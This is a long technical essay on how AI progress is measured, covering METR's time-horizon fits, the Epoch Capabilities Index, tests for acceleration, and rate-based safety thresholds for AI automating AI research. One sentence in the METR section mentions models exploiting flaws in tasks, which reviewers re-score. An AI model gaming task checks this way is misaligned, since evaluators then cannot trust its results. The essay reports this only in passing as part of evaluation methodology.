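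The inflection point was not in June 2025, although these measurements are imprecise. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on its earlier tasks, and the November figure comes from a different set. But even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above 4.6 hours. The growth rate is also evidence against a June inflection. On a logistic curve, the doubling time at the inflection point is already twice what it was at the start, and it keeps getting longer. Kinniment and colleagues instead found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the original seven-month trend.

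The fit went wrong partly because Ge and colleagues minimised error in raw time, so the few newest models, with horizons of hours, counted for far more than the older ones, with horizons of seconds or minutes. A slight flattening among the newest models could therefore bend the whole curve. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives errors of the same percentage equal weight. Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic and 340 for METR's exponential, but acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the two curves were fitted to different targets.

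They also proposed a second model, in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. Its inflection point for reasoning was 6 June 2026. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's trend until early July 2026, so only results since then can distinguish the model from the trend. The rapid doubling in November counts against this model as well, although it has been tested over a much shorter period.

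Ge and colleagues did not claim to have a reliable forecast. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports their point about fragility. It fitted four kinds of curve to METR's results for models up to GPT-5.2, and all four fitted about equally well. Steady exponential growth reached a time horizon of one month in September 2028 on average, while the curve with a maximum almost never reached one month. Normalising to that maximum would have meant taking the end of the scale from one curve when three others fitted the data about as well.

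### When a fitted endpoint is useful

Dividing by a fitted maximum is a good way to compare how quickly curves approach their limits, if the data extend past the bend. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use it to compare methods of reinforcement learning. Their curve gives the score R after an amount of computing C:

(R − R₀) / (A − R₀) = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^B)

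R₀ is the starting score, A is the fitted maximum, and M is the amount of compute at which the run has made half of its total gain. The left side is the normalised score, with R₀ and A as its references. B controls how quickly the curve rises. Reaching 90% of the total gain takes 9M of compute when B = 1 and 3M when B = 2.

Khatri and colleagues report A and B separately, and two of their comparisons show why this matters. Changing how the computers shared the work of generating answers and updating the model left the maximum about the same, but the run approached it faster. A chart that divides each run by its own maximum shows that improvement correctly. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the maximum from 0.52 to 0.61. The same kind of chart would hide this gain, which was one of the largest they found.

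Their data are also much better suited to the method than a handful of model releases, because each curve follows one model through one training run. Every 100 training steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem. They drew the fitted part of each curve as a solid line and the extrapolation as a dashed one, then trained for longer to check the extrapolation. For their largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics chip) and correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000. Some less stable methods followed their curves less closely.

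*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same idea to small language models and limits it to runs that had begun to level off. Only runs with 20-million-parameter models qualified, because larger models would have needed about ten times as much compute per run. Across the ten runs, the fitted maxima ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, each with a 90% interval, and models with better initial training had higher maxima. Dividing each run by its own maximum would have removed these differences, which were the finding.

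Model releases rarely meet these conditions. Successive models come from different methods, data and developers, whereas a training run is one process. Modis accepts S-curve forecasts only while the kinds of events that shaped the past continue, and a new training method may or may not be such an event. A tester who still uses a fitted endpoint should apply the same value to all the models and report it with its interval, for example "92% of an estimated maximum of 65% (95% interval 52–78%)". If the interval has no useful upper limit, the tester should say that the curve is still rising and report raw scores.

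Testers can often compare inference budgets more simply, without a maximum, by picking a raw score and measuring how many tokens each model needs to reach it. In the two-model example, the older model reaches 35% with 10 million tokens. Interpolating between the measured points on a logarithmic scale gives about 75 million for the newer one. The two models' normalised curves were identical, even though the newer model needs about seven and a half times as many tokens to reach the same score.

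## Reporting a fitted time horizon instead of a success rate

A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds at a fixed rate, usually 50%, whereas a success rate is the share of a fixed set of tasks that the model completes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon at METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, to express what AI systems can do in terms of human ability. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long the model works. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

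### From repeated attempts to one number

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them under timed conditions and uses the geometric mean of only the successful times as the task's length. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

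A model then attempts each task six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as pass or fail, and reviewers re-score attempts in which the model exploited a flaw in the task. Some tasks are closely related, so METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's passes and failures:

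p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and log is the natural logarithm. The fit finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

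h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Two models with the same 50% horizon of two hours can be very different:

| Task length | Success if β = 1 | Success if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 80% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 67% | 59% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 33% |

The first model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the second's is 7.5 minutes. The first is the better choice for short jobs and the second for long ones, but a chart of 50% horizons puts them at the same height.

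Real models differ in this way too. GPT-5's β is about 0.84. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon as only 27 minutes, about the same as older models' 80% horizons. The ratio of Opus 4.5's two horizons implies a lower β of about 0.58.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average over tasks, many of which the model always passes or always fails. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that for 83% of model-task pairs, every attempt had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Running each task more often therefore adds little information, and a more precise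 horizon needs more tasks.

### Why small gains become large multiples

Suppose two models have the same slope and succeed on tasks of some length with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The ratio of their horizons is

h₂/h₁ = (odds₂/odds₁)^(1/β)

where the odds are p/(1 − p). With Claude Opus 4.5's slope, multiplying the odds by 1.5 doubles the horizon. On tasks where a model used to succeed 50% of the time, that means a rise to 60%. Where it used to succeed 10% or 90% of the time, a rise to 14% or 93% is enough. Four such steps take success on the first group of tasks from 50% to 84% and make the horizon 16 times as long.

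Steady progress must look different on the two scales because success rates stop at 100% and horizons have no upper limit, so neither figure exaggerates the other. But the exponent 1/β magnifies errors. At this slope, a sampling error that raises the measured success rate from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon, just as a real improvement would.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides real data for a comparison. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's coding agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI did not convert these rates into time horizons. The conversions below treat all tasks in a band as having the same length, the geometric mean of the band's limits (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

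| Calculated horizon | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, separate slopes | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 50%, one shared slope | 37 minutes | 2 hours 30 minutes | 4.1-fold |
| 80%, separate slopes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| 80%, one shared slope | 7 minutes | 28 minutes | 4.1-fold |

The 50% horizon fitted to the same four percentages doubles every 5.0 months or every 3.5 months, depending on whether the curves for the two months have the same slope. All the 80% horizons and both March 50% horizons are extrapolations below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Four percentages are far too few for a serious fit, but horizons fitted to METR's much larger data set show the same sensitivity to the slope.

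### Better results, shorter horizon

In March 2026, METR published a sensitivity analysis of its method after finding a mistake in it. The fit had penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

A flatter curve gives a strong model a longer horizon because most of the tasks are shorter than the horizon, and the fit depends mainly on those tasks. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. A curve through that point with β = 1 reaches 50% at four hours, and one with β = 0.8 at 5.7 hours. For weak models, whose horizons are shorter than most of the tasks, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon.

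As an experiment, METR then changed every failure in Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so even an occasional failure there strongly affects the fit. If the curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success, a failure adds ten times as much to the log loss as a failure on a task with a 50% chance. A few such failures can therefore flatten the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Removing them makes the curve steeper and moves that point back to shorter ones.

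Two invented models show how this could produce a false reversal. Each model's curve passes exactly through its success rates at two task lengths.

| | Success at 15 minutes | Success at 4 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 90% | 60% | 7.5 hours | 53 minutes |
| Newer model | 99% | 62% | 5.6 hours | 2 hours 11 minutes |

The newer model is better at both task lengths, yet its headline time horizon is a quarter shorter. A model that gets worse on short tasks can just as easily appear to have improved.

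Giving all models the same slope prevents this. If β is fixed and every model attempts the same tasks with the same weights, a model with a higher weighted success rate always has a longer fitted horizon, so the two measures rank the models identically. A shared slope was also the best of the methods METR compared at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian compared shared and separate slopes on 12 measures of accuracy, and the shared slope was more accurate on 11. However, a shared slope can't show real differences in reliability between models, so testers who use it should also publish success rates by task length.

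### One model, several horizons

Most of METR's other checks on Claude Opus 4.6 shortened its 50% horizon. Some of the values below are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Failures under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h | just over 2 h |
| Same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
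| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did far better than its predecessor, and METR considers those successes legitimate. If they are, the seven-hour figure is no more correct than the 12-hour one, and the difference shows how much a few long tasks can affect the estimate.

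The correction for task lengths addresses noise in the measured lengths. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks that appear longest are mostly ones whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

To estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths, METR added more noise, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The procedure is rough, and METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%. In a simpler check, capping all task lengths at eight hours reduced recent horizons by only 10–15%.

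METR regards the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, contains every value in the table. But most of the analysis choices shift the estimates for the newest models in the same direction and affect older models less, so they can change the slope of the trend as well as the latest point.

Horizon estimates for older models depend on the assumed relationship between task length and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let this relationship curve instead of forcing it to be a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In their fit, difficulty barely changes with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, so equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in capability. For several older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals.

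### At the edge of the task suite

None of METR's tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR had measured human completion times for five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. It issued its warning about time horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

The warning makes sense because the tasks cover so little of the curve. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.6, the predicted success rate on a 30-hour task is still 41%. The tasks provide almost no information about the lower half of the curve, so the formula determines its shape there. If a model passed every attempt at every task, the fit would have no solution, because a longer horizon would always fit the results slightly better.

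The intervals are lopsided because a model's failures on long tasks limit how high its fitted horizon can be, and the strongest models have few such failures. In Lee's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end is 5.5 times the central estimate, while the central estimate is less than 2.5 times the lower end.

The remedy is longer tasks, which METR had by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. Their 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks and does not mean the same as 27 hours on the earlier suite, since changing the tasks can change a model's measured horizon even if the model stays the same.

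### How the tasks and the starting year change the trend

An earlier revision shows how large that effect can be. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, it retested 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which is just below the old 95% interval. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to the older model's therefore rose from 16 to 59.

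METR switched to different testing software at the same time. On the old tasks, the switch alone changed GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributes most of the overall change to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

With older models shifting down and newer ones up, the trend became steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
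|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the top-right figure combines those models' old horizons with the newer models' new ones. The starting year affects the doubling time even more than the tasks do. Horizons grow 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days, and 17-fold with one of 89 days. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should therefore name the first model in the fit and the version of the task suite.

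The table also shows why several growth curves fit the same data. A single exponential should give roughly the same doubling time whatever the starting year, but in the table later starts give much faster growth. METR's original study found that an exponential fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, and METR has kept the exponential since then.

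*METR Time Horizons* interprets this as two exponentials, with horizons growing about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the rest of the budget. The 3.6-month doubling time in November 2026 shows no sign of slowing yet. A curve whose growth rate keeps increasing could also describe the data. In the previous section's comparison of four curves, even one with a maximum fitted METR's results up to GPT-5.2 about as well.

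These choices make a large difference only when the trend is extrapolated beyond the data. A horizon has to double 2.6 times to grow from 27 hours to 160 hours, about a month of work. This takes about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling, and a year and a half at the original seven months.

### Horizons relative to METR's human testers

METR's task lengths are based on how long its human testers took, but the 50% threshold does not reflect how reliable those testers were. A logistic curve fitted to their success rates gives them a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes, because many of their attempts failed. Those failures lower the success rate but are left out of the task lengths, which are based only on people who finished the task.

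One alternative, the human-relative horizon, is the task length at which a model's curve crosses the testers' curve. Below that length the model is more reliable than the testers. If h and β belong to the model, and H and B to the testers, the curves cross at the length t where

log t = (β log h − B log H)/(β − B)

GPT-5's human-relative horizon is about four and a half hours, compared with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Across models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months over the same period. A hyperbola fitted to the human-relative horizons implied that models would overtake the testers at every task length around the middle of 2026.

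Claude Opus 4.5 came out soon afterwards, with a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The number is this large because the model's slope was almost the same as the testers', which put the formula's denominator close to zero. The two curves cross at a task length where both predict a success rate near zero. The analyst who proposed the measure warned against reading much into this value, and took it to mean that the model had roughly caught up with METR's testers.

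METR has played down comparisons with its testers' success rates because it did not give the testers suitable incentives to finish the tasks. On the fitted curve, testers succeed on about 22% of 16-hour tasks. If stronger testers succeeded on 50%, Claude Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon would drop from 444 billion minutes to 36, slightly below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.

The proposal's author accepts that the baseline is weak and would like METR to collect a better one, but argues that an imperfect human comparison is more useful than a threshold with no known link to human performance. Extending the testers' curve to month-long tasks gives people about a 3% chance of success, so it would be odd to require a model to reach 50% before calling it as good as a person.

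That is a fair objection to treating the 50% horizon as a measure of distance from human ability, but the crossing point is a poor replacement because it becomes unstable just as models approach the human baseline. Comparing success rates at fixed task lengths avoids this problem. On one-hour tasks, the fitted curves give GPT-5 about 67% and the testers 57%. On 16-hour tasks, they give GPT-5 about 16% and the testers 22%. A better set of human results would move these figures by percentage points rather than by a factor of billions.

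### Time horizons for cyber tasks

In misuse evaluation, the method is mainly used for cybersecurity. AISI's December 2025 trends report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold each year. METR later estimated a faster doubling time of 3.6 months. The difference isn't evidence that cyber skills lag behind other skills, because the two estimates are almost a year apart and use different tasks, and METR's figures ranged from three to six and a half months depending on the starting year.

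Token budgets affect a cyber horizon more than they affect a success rate. If a larger budget raised success from 50% to 58% on tasks near a model's horizon, and β were 0.6, the horizon would become 1.7 times as long. Newer models gain more from extra tokens, so giving every model the same small budget would also make the doubling time look longer than it is.

Refusals can raise a fitted time horizon as well as lower it. Suppose the newer model in the invented pair above refuses some of the 15-minute tasks but none of the four-hour ones, and the tester counts refusals as failures. If its success on the 15-minute tasks falls from 99% to 90%, its 50% horizon rises from 5.6 hours to 8.9. If the model instead refuses a tenth of the attempts at both lengths, its 50% horizon rises only to 5.7 hours, but its 80% horizon drops from 2 hours 11 minutes to 43 minutes.

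A new safeguard could therefore make a model look more dangerous on a chart of 50% horizons, or appear to have no effect. Testing with reduced safeguards avoids this. But a tester who wants to know what the public can obtain should report success rates at each task length, with refusals counted, rather than a single horizon.

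## Capability indices and rates of progress measured against a past trend

A capability index gives each model a single number by combining results from many tests, including tests that most of the models never took. It is broader than a time horizon, which summarises a model's results on one suite of tasks. The best known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the ECI's method. An index can follow progress for longer than any one of its tests, because most tests are too hard for early models and soon too easy for later ones.

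### How the index joins tests

The index predicts each score with one formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α is high for a test whose questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the score a lot. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, with log h in place of C and log t in place of D.

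Models that take more than one test put those tests on a common scale. If every slope is 1, a model A that scores 73% on test P and 27% on test Q is one unit above P and one unit below Q, so Q is two units harder than P. Model B takes only Q and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above Q and two units above A. B is therefore three units above P, and the formula predicts that it would score 95% on P.

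Real data don't fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues estimate every C, D and α at once, choosing the values that minimise the squared errors. Their data set has 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests, which covers less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and test. They leave out models scored on three or fewer tests because too few tests would link them to the other models.

### The zero, the unit and the curve

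Adding the same number to every capability C and difficulty D leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every slope α. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

Epoch AI has since moved to a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the anchor is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same estimates would put GPT-4 at about 125. GPT-5's value is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the old scale and 1.2 times on the new one, and neither ratio is meaningful. Ho and colleagues suggest using differences instead, with the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as the unit. By that measure, o1-mini is about half a unit above GPT-4.

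Ho and colleagues assume a logistic curve because it is simple and because test scores usually follow an S-shape over time. They also assume that a single number can describe a model, which they acknowledge is not strictly true. For example, Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and fell short on GeoBench, a test that uses images.

### A refit can move old models

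Because the fit estimates model values and test difficulties together, a new result for one model can change another model's value. Suppose an older model took only test Q, which has a slope of 1, and scored 20%. This puts the model 1.39 units below Q's difficulty. If the first fit gives Q a difficulty of 3.0, the model's value is 1.61. Stronger models then take Q and do better than expected, and a refit lowers Q's difficulty to 2.5. The older model's value drops to 1.11 without a retest, so it now ranks below a model that has a value of 1.40 from other tests.

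Real shifts should be smaller, since the average model in the data has more than seven scores. But the direction is realistic. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

Refitting the index can change the order of two models, which a fixed linear rescaling can't do. Tying the scale to WinoGrande stops the zero and the unit from drifting between fits, but the order can still change. Anyone who compares two models, or two rates of progress, should take all the values from the same fit and give its date.

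### How a fall disappears into a rising index

In the next invented example, two models take the same three tests, and each test has a slope of 1. The last column gives the newer model's predicted scores at its fitted capability.

| Test | Difficulty | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 73% | 65% | 84% |
| Medium | 1 | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| Hard | 2 | 27% | 50% | 42% |
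| Fitted capability | | 1.00 | 1.68 | |

The newer model scores 8 points lower on the easy test, yet its capability on the index is 0.68 units higher. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so at that rate the increase equals about 15 months of progress. A chart of the index shows neither the lower score nor the 19-point gap between the predicted and actual results on the easy test.

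Ordinary averages also hide falls in individual test scores, but the index gives the least weight to tests that a model has nearly mastered. In a least-squares fit, each error is weighted by the steepness of the curve at that point, and the logistic curve is only about a fifth as steep at a predicted score of 95% as at 50%. A 10-point fall on the nearly mastered test therefore lowers the index about as much as a 2-point fall on a test where the model was at 50%. If the easy test were about biology and the other two about coding, a biosecurity team would need the biology chart regardless of how the index changed.

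### The argument that capability has no good vertical axis

In 2026, critics of AI progress charts argued that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. If one model beats another on a good test, it is probably more capable, but the test doesn't establish how much more. Claims that progress is accelerating depend on the sizes of these gaps, which the scores don't provide.

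The size of the gaps between models on a capability index depends on the curve assumed to relate capability to score. Suppose three models are released a year apart and score 50%, 70% and 90% on a single test with a slope of 1. The table shows these scores converted into capability using four different curves.

| Assumed curve | Gain in first year | Gain in second year | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
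| Straight line | 20 points | 20 points | none |
| Normal (thinner tails) | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1.4-fold |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.6-fold |
| Cauchy (thicker tails) | 0.73 | 2.35 | 3.2-fold |

All four curves put the models in the same order. The choice of curve determines whether progress appears steady or appears to have more than tripled its pace, and that choice can't be tested with these three scores.

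Comparing an index with time horizons raises the same problem. Ho and colleagues found that ECI values predict METR's time horizons fairly well (R² = 0.85), using this conversion:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, steady growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, so a straight line on a chart of the index becomes an exponential curve on a chart of the time horizon.

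Treating time horizons as amounts of capability leads to odd conclusions. The critics use figures that put the 50% horizon at 4 hours 53 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured this way, the increase of 7 hours 6 minutes would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. The critics suggest that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. If so, steady progress would produce an exponential rise in time horizons.

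### Replies, and the problem of tests made for current models

A speed-up is a ratio of two slopes, so the scale's arbitrary zero and unit don't affect it. Moving the zero leaves both slopes unchanged, and changing the unit multiplies both by the same number, which cancels in the ratio. A 2-fold speed-up on Ho and colleagues' original scale is still 2-fold on the scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

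The curve's shape still matters for an index, but less than for a single test. The four curves above disagree most near 0% and 100%. An index with tests at many levels of difficulty can place most models using tests on which they get mid-range scores, where all four curves are nearly straight. The critics accept that other shapes would mainly change fine details, such as the gap between two neighbouring releases. They report that models' ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with their ranks, so a chart of ranks alone, which ignores the sizes of the gaps, would look similar.

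But that correlation also supports the critics. If ranks alone reproduce most of the chart, its shape may depend a good deal on how often companies release models. A company that split one big upgrade into ten small releases would climb nine more ranks for the same improvement.

Their main objection is that researchers design tests around current models. A new test is useful only if it separates the models people want to compare, so test-makers aim at what those models can nearly do. If real progress slowed just as new tests became better at separating models with small differences, the index might still rise in a straight line. The fit is supposed to detect such a change through the slopes, but that works only if every test has the same curve shape, and there's no particular reason to expect that.

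I find this harder to answer than the point about curve shapes, because adding more tests of the same kind doesn't help.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures. Epoch AI fitted the early data for each measure with eight kinds of growth curve, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months, added a data point and repeated the process.

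| Measure | What it covers | Evidence of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | many tests | strong |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | mainly software tasks | strong |
| Mathematics index | several mathematics tests | strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools | none |

On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure, so the growth rate remains uncertain.

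By default, Epoch AI kept only models that set a new record, so scores in its data could only rise. Its broad conclusions also held when it used all the main numbered releases from three developers, and when it used a daily version of the data that keeps frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

These checks account for release frequency but not test design. The three measures that accelerated all concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have focused their training. They also combine older tests with newer ones. According to the critics, tests released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times those of earlier tests in the ECI fit, and METR's acceleration begins near the point where models finish the short tasks in its suite and move on to longer ones. The measures could therefore agree because they share a flaw.

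WeirdML V2 is the same test over the whole period, and it shows no acceleration, as the critics would expect. But it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily have gone unnoticed. Epoch AI also points out that the test's tight limits on attempts and tools differ from the conditions that recent training has targeted. A better check would need a test from before 2024 that is hard enough to separate today's models, and few tests have that range.

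### The speed-up depends on the reference period

Even on an agreed scale, someone has to decide which past rate counts as normal. Suppose an index grew by 8 points a year in 2022 and 2023, by 15 a year in 2024 and 2025, and by 30 in 2026.

| Reference period | Average growth (points a year) | Speed-up in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 8 | 3.75-fold |
| 2024–2025 | 15 | 2-fold |
| 2022–2025 | 11.5 | 2.6-fold |

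A low past rate makes any speed-up multiple large, as a low value of the lower reference did in earlier sections. If growth stays at 30 points in 2027 and each year is compared with the previous one, the speed-up falls to 1-fold, although progress is as fast as before.

Anthropic faced a related choice when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It uses its own version of the ECI, known as the AECI, which includes internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that its values are therefore not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic fitted one straight line before a breakpoint and another after it, and tried three breakpoints, which the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists:

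| Breakpoint | Growth before (points a year) | Growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28-fold |

Moving the breakpoint hardly changes the earlier rate, but the later rate more than doubles with the last breakpoint, because so little time remains after Opus 4.6 that the fitted line depends heavily on Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also had large error bars, since few tests were hard enough for it. Depending on the breakpoint, the same data could put the company just below a 2-fold threshold, exactly on it or far above it.

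Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview and scored lower. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in the comments on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above the earlier trend line and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 didn't enter the speed-up calculation directly because it set no record. Counting only record-setting models is reasonable for measuring the best a company can do, but then a later, weaker model doesn't affect the reported rate.

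### Rates of progress as safety thresholds

AI companies have committed to taking extra precautions when their models reach certain capability thresholds, but they word these thresholds differently, which makes them hard for outsiders to compare or check. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common minimum thresholds. For cyber and biological misuse, they start from expected harm. For AI that automates AI research, which has no single path to harm, they use the rate of progress, in three steps: measure AI progress, determine a baseline trend, and check whether a model breaks it. They consider this threshold workable now and say it covers the wording used by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

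The baseline could be the company's own past trend or the whole industry's, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a company's index might have grown by 15 points a year until late 2025 and by 30 since, while the industry's best models improved by 12 points a year until mid-2024 and by 24 since.

| Baseline | Rate (points a year) | Company's speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Industry before mid-2024 | 12 | 2.5-fold |
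| Company before late 2025 | 15 | 2-fold |
| Industry since mid-2024 | 24 | 1.25-fold |

nostalgebraist described a similar pattern in November 2026 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread. The industry's best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because OpenAI sped up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they too began improving about twice as fast. Each company's rate of improvement doubled only once, so the two doublings do not mean that the industry is moving at four times its original pace.

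When each company is measured against its own past trend, one that is behind can cross the threshold just by adopting a method its rivals already use. Measuring against the industry's past trend avoids this, but if that baseline keeps updating and every company speeds up together, none of them crosses the threshold. For a threshold meant to catch AI speeding up its own development, missing a shared speed-up seems worse than a false alarm. Fixing the reference period in advance prevents that miss, and reporting both baselines would help identify companies that are only catching up.

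### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed its staff. In the summary that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR judges from several kinds of evidence that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The AECI alone gives a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

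METR also expresses the result as time. In a passage quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it says the past year's progress on tests was equivalent to the progress made from October 2023 to October 2025. That period starts five months earlier than the one in the main conclusion, which probably matters little because Anthropic's earlier trend, unlike the invented series above, was close to a straight line.

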